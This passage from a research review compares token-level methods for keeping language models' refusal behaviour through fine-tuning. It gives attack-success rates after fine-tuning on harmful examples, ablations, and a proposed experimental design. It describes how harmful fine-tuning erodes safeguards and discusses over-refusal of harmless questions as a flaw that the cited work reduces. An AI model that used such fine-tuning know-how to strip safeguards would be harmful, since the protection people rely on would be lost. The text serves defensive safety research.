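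The paper first tests these words at run time. Raising the logits of the top 50 by 5 at every step reduced the ASR of a Qwen2.5-7B model from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random vocabulary items gave 35.0%. Adding 5 is a large change, since it multiplies each word's odds against an unchanged word by about 148. Banning the 50 words entirely raised the ASR only to 41.5%, so the model still responded safely to 58.5% of the requests without them. This counts against the paper's conclusion that the model can't make good use of other words to refuse.

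During fine-tuning, the paper's method, PACT, penalises the model when its predictions for the safety tokens move away from the original model's. The penalty applies at every position in every response. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news-classification examples and 500 harmful ones. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.5% after fine-tuning with PACT. Accuracy on the news task was almost the same for both.

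The ablation shows how much of this comes from focusing on a few words. Each row adds a component to the one above it.

| Constraint during fine-tuning | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Keep predictions for the whole vocabulary close to the original | 73.0% |
| Apply this only to the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| Constrain the higher-scoring safety tokens more | 51.5% |
| Also use the original model's predictions without the prompt | 10.5% |
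| Rely less on those predictions later in the response | 13.5% |

Restricting the constraint to safety tokens reduced the attack success rate by only 4 points. By far the largest improvement came from showing the original model the response without the prompt, so that a harmful request can't distort the predictions the new model has to match. The ablation doesn't test this change with the constraint applied to the whole vocabulary or to random words, so the safety tokens may matter less than the paper's title suggests.

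Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use an even smaller set of words. They penalise the squared change in the logits of "I", "cannot" or "can't" at every position. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, applying the penalty to "I" alone reduced the rate of harmful responses from 62.3% to 0.0%. In the most damaging Alpaca setting, it reduced the rate from 31.7% to 0.0%.

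The constraint also helped with tasks unrelated to refusal. In one LoRA setting where ordinary fine-tuning became unstable, it raised average accuracy on commonsense questions from 54.8% to 70.8%. This suggests that fixing even one logit at every position works partly by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model in general. If so, constraining a word unrelated to safety should also protect refusal to some extent.

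Both methods specify which predictions a developer should hold steady, but they don't identify the training text that would otherwise have changed them. The word "I" is the same vocabulary item in a harmless story and at the start of a refusal, but training on it could have very different effects in each case.

### Filtering pretraining tokens with a classifier

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* selects tokens with a classifier that reads the text, so it needs neither influence scores nor a reference model of the behaviour. The aim was to prevent models from learning medicine, used as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

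The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features of a language model that activate on medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, to cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. A small classifier trained on these labels could then process the pretraining data with little compute. It reads the text in both directions because the meaning of a word like "virus" may only become clear from what follows.

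Filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents. In models with 521 million parameters, it reduced medical ability by the same amount while harming performance on biology less. An unfiltered model could match the loss on medical text of the largest token-filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of their training compute. Matching document-filtered models of that size took about 1/30.

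The 7,000-fold figure comes from removal, which drops the loss on each medical token, as masking does, and also replaces the token with a placeholder. Removal makes the missing knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning than masking does. Models with masked tokens needed about three times as much medical text as a model treated with a standard unlearning method, and models with removed tokens needed about thirteen times as much.

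Removal and masking also had different effects on refusal. The researchers trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with masking refused new medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. A model trained with document-level filtering had trouble telling the two kinds of question apart and refused both at similar rates.

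The same classifier chose the tokens each time, but the effect on refusal depended on what the researchers did with them. They suggest that removing the tokens makes refusal easier because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction wouldn't help with most harmful requests, which use ordinary words for a harmful purpose.

The classifier finds tokens about medicine, but the researchers acknowledge that other tokens may also contribute to medical ability. They don't compare the classifier with influence scores. It worked well enough that a gradient method would be worth the extra computation only if it found a good deal of important text that isn't recognisably medical. For refusal, more of the important text may be hard to recognise because it looks harmless.

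### A decisive comparison

A decisive experiment would choose training tokens in several ways, treat them identically and measure refusal. Existing studies cover parts of this design.

| Study | What it compares | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coalson and colleagues | Masking and penalising the same tokens | Other ways of choosing tokens, and refusal |
| *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* | Loss differences and chance, with equal masking | Gradient norm, influence and a classifier |
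| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Masking and removing the same tokens | Gradient-based choices and harmful requests |
| Luo and colleagues | Norm, loss, influence and chance, with equal rewriting | Single tokens |

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did closely related work in *DeShortcut-Align*, which compares methods for choosing tokens in prompts. They wanted to stop a reasoning model from refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words. They selected the words in harmful prompts that seemed to trigger refusals, had GPT-4o write harmless questions with the same words, and added these questions with helpful answers to the training data. Their own selection method replaces one prompt token at a time with a neutral mask and measures how much the log-probability of the refusal changes.

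| How they chose the prompt tokens | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added questions | 90.2% | 48.7% |
| At random | 80.2% | 35.3% |
| By gradient | 80.1% | 34.3% |
| By attention weights | 85.3% | 32.7% |
| By masking each token | 85.9% | 28.0% |

Choosing tokens by gradient gave almost the same result as choosing them at random, while masking each token did better on both measures. The gradients here measure how a refusal depends on the prompt, so the result doesn't directly apply to scores for training tokens. But almost all of the 14-point drop in needless refusals came from adding harmless questions, and without the random control it would have seemed to come from gradient selection.

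An experiment on training tokens could start from the 64,000 Tulu 3 examples that Luo and colleagues used. Researchers would select response tokens separately by gradient norm, loss, contrastive influence score, a classifier that labels tokens in context, and random choice. Each method would select the same number of tokens, for example 0.5%, 2% or 10% of the total, and the researchers would mask those tokens and retrain the model. Penalties and replacements would each need a complete set of runs, because mixing interventions would repeat the problem in the main IF-Guide comparison.

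Selecting equal numbers of tokens isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because masking tokens with large gradients removes more of the training signal than masking the same number of easy tokens. Selecting tokens by gradient norm or loss would also pick many opening tokens, which often determine whether a response is a refusal. The design therefore needs a second random control that matches the influence-selected tokens in gradient norm and position. If influence-based selection beats the ordinary random control but not the matched one, the direction of the gradient has not improved the selection.

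The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs. If the ASR has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across seeds, then with eight runs per condition the difference between two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/8) = 2.5 points, so a true difference of 5 points would be just about detectable. Six selection methods, three amounts and eight seeds make 144 runs, plus eight without masking. This is a lot of training but feasible for a model with one billion parameters, and the most informative conditions could then be repeated on a larger model.

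The same judge should score every model on the same plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Masking the tokens that most strengthen refusal should make the model refuse less, and masking those that most weaken it should make it refuse more. Testing both ends of the ranking would show whether the sign of the score predicts the direction of the change, which was doubtful when Luo and colleagues rewrote whole examples.

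The same design would work for benign fine-tuning, where a chat model that already refuses harmful requests is trained on data with no harmful answers. A classifier that detects harmful content should do no better than chance on this data, so any advantage of influence scores should be easiest to see here. The learning rate should be high enough that ordinary fine-tuning clearly weakens refusal, because otherwise masking would have no damage to prevent.
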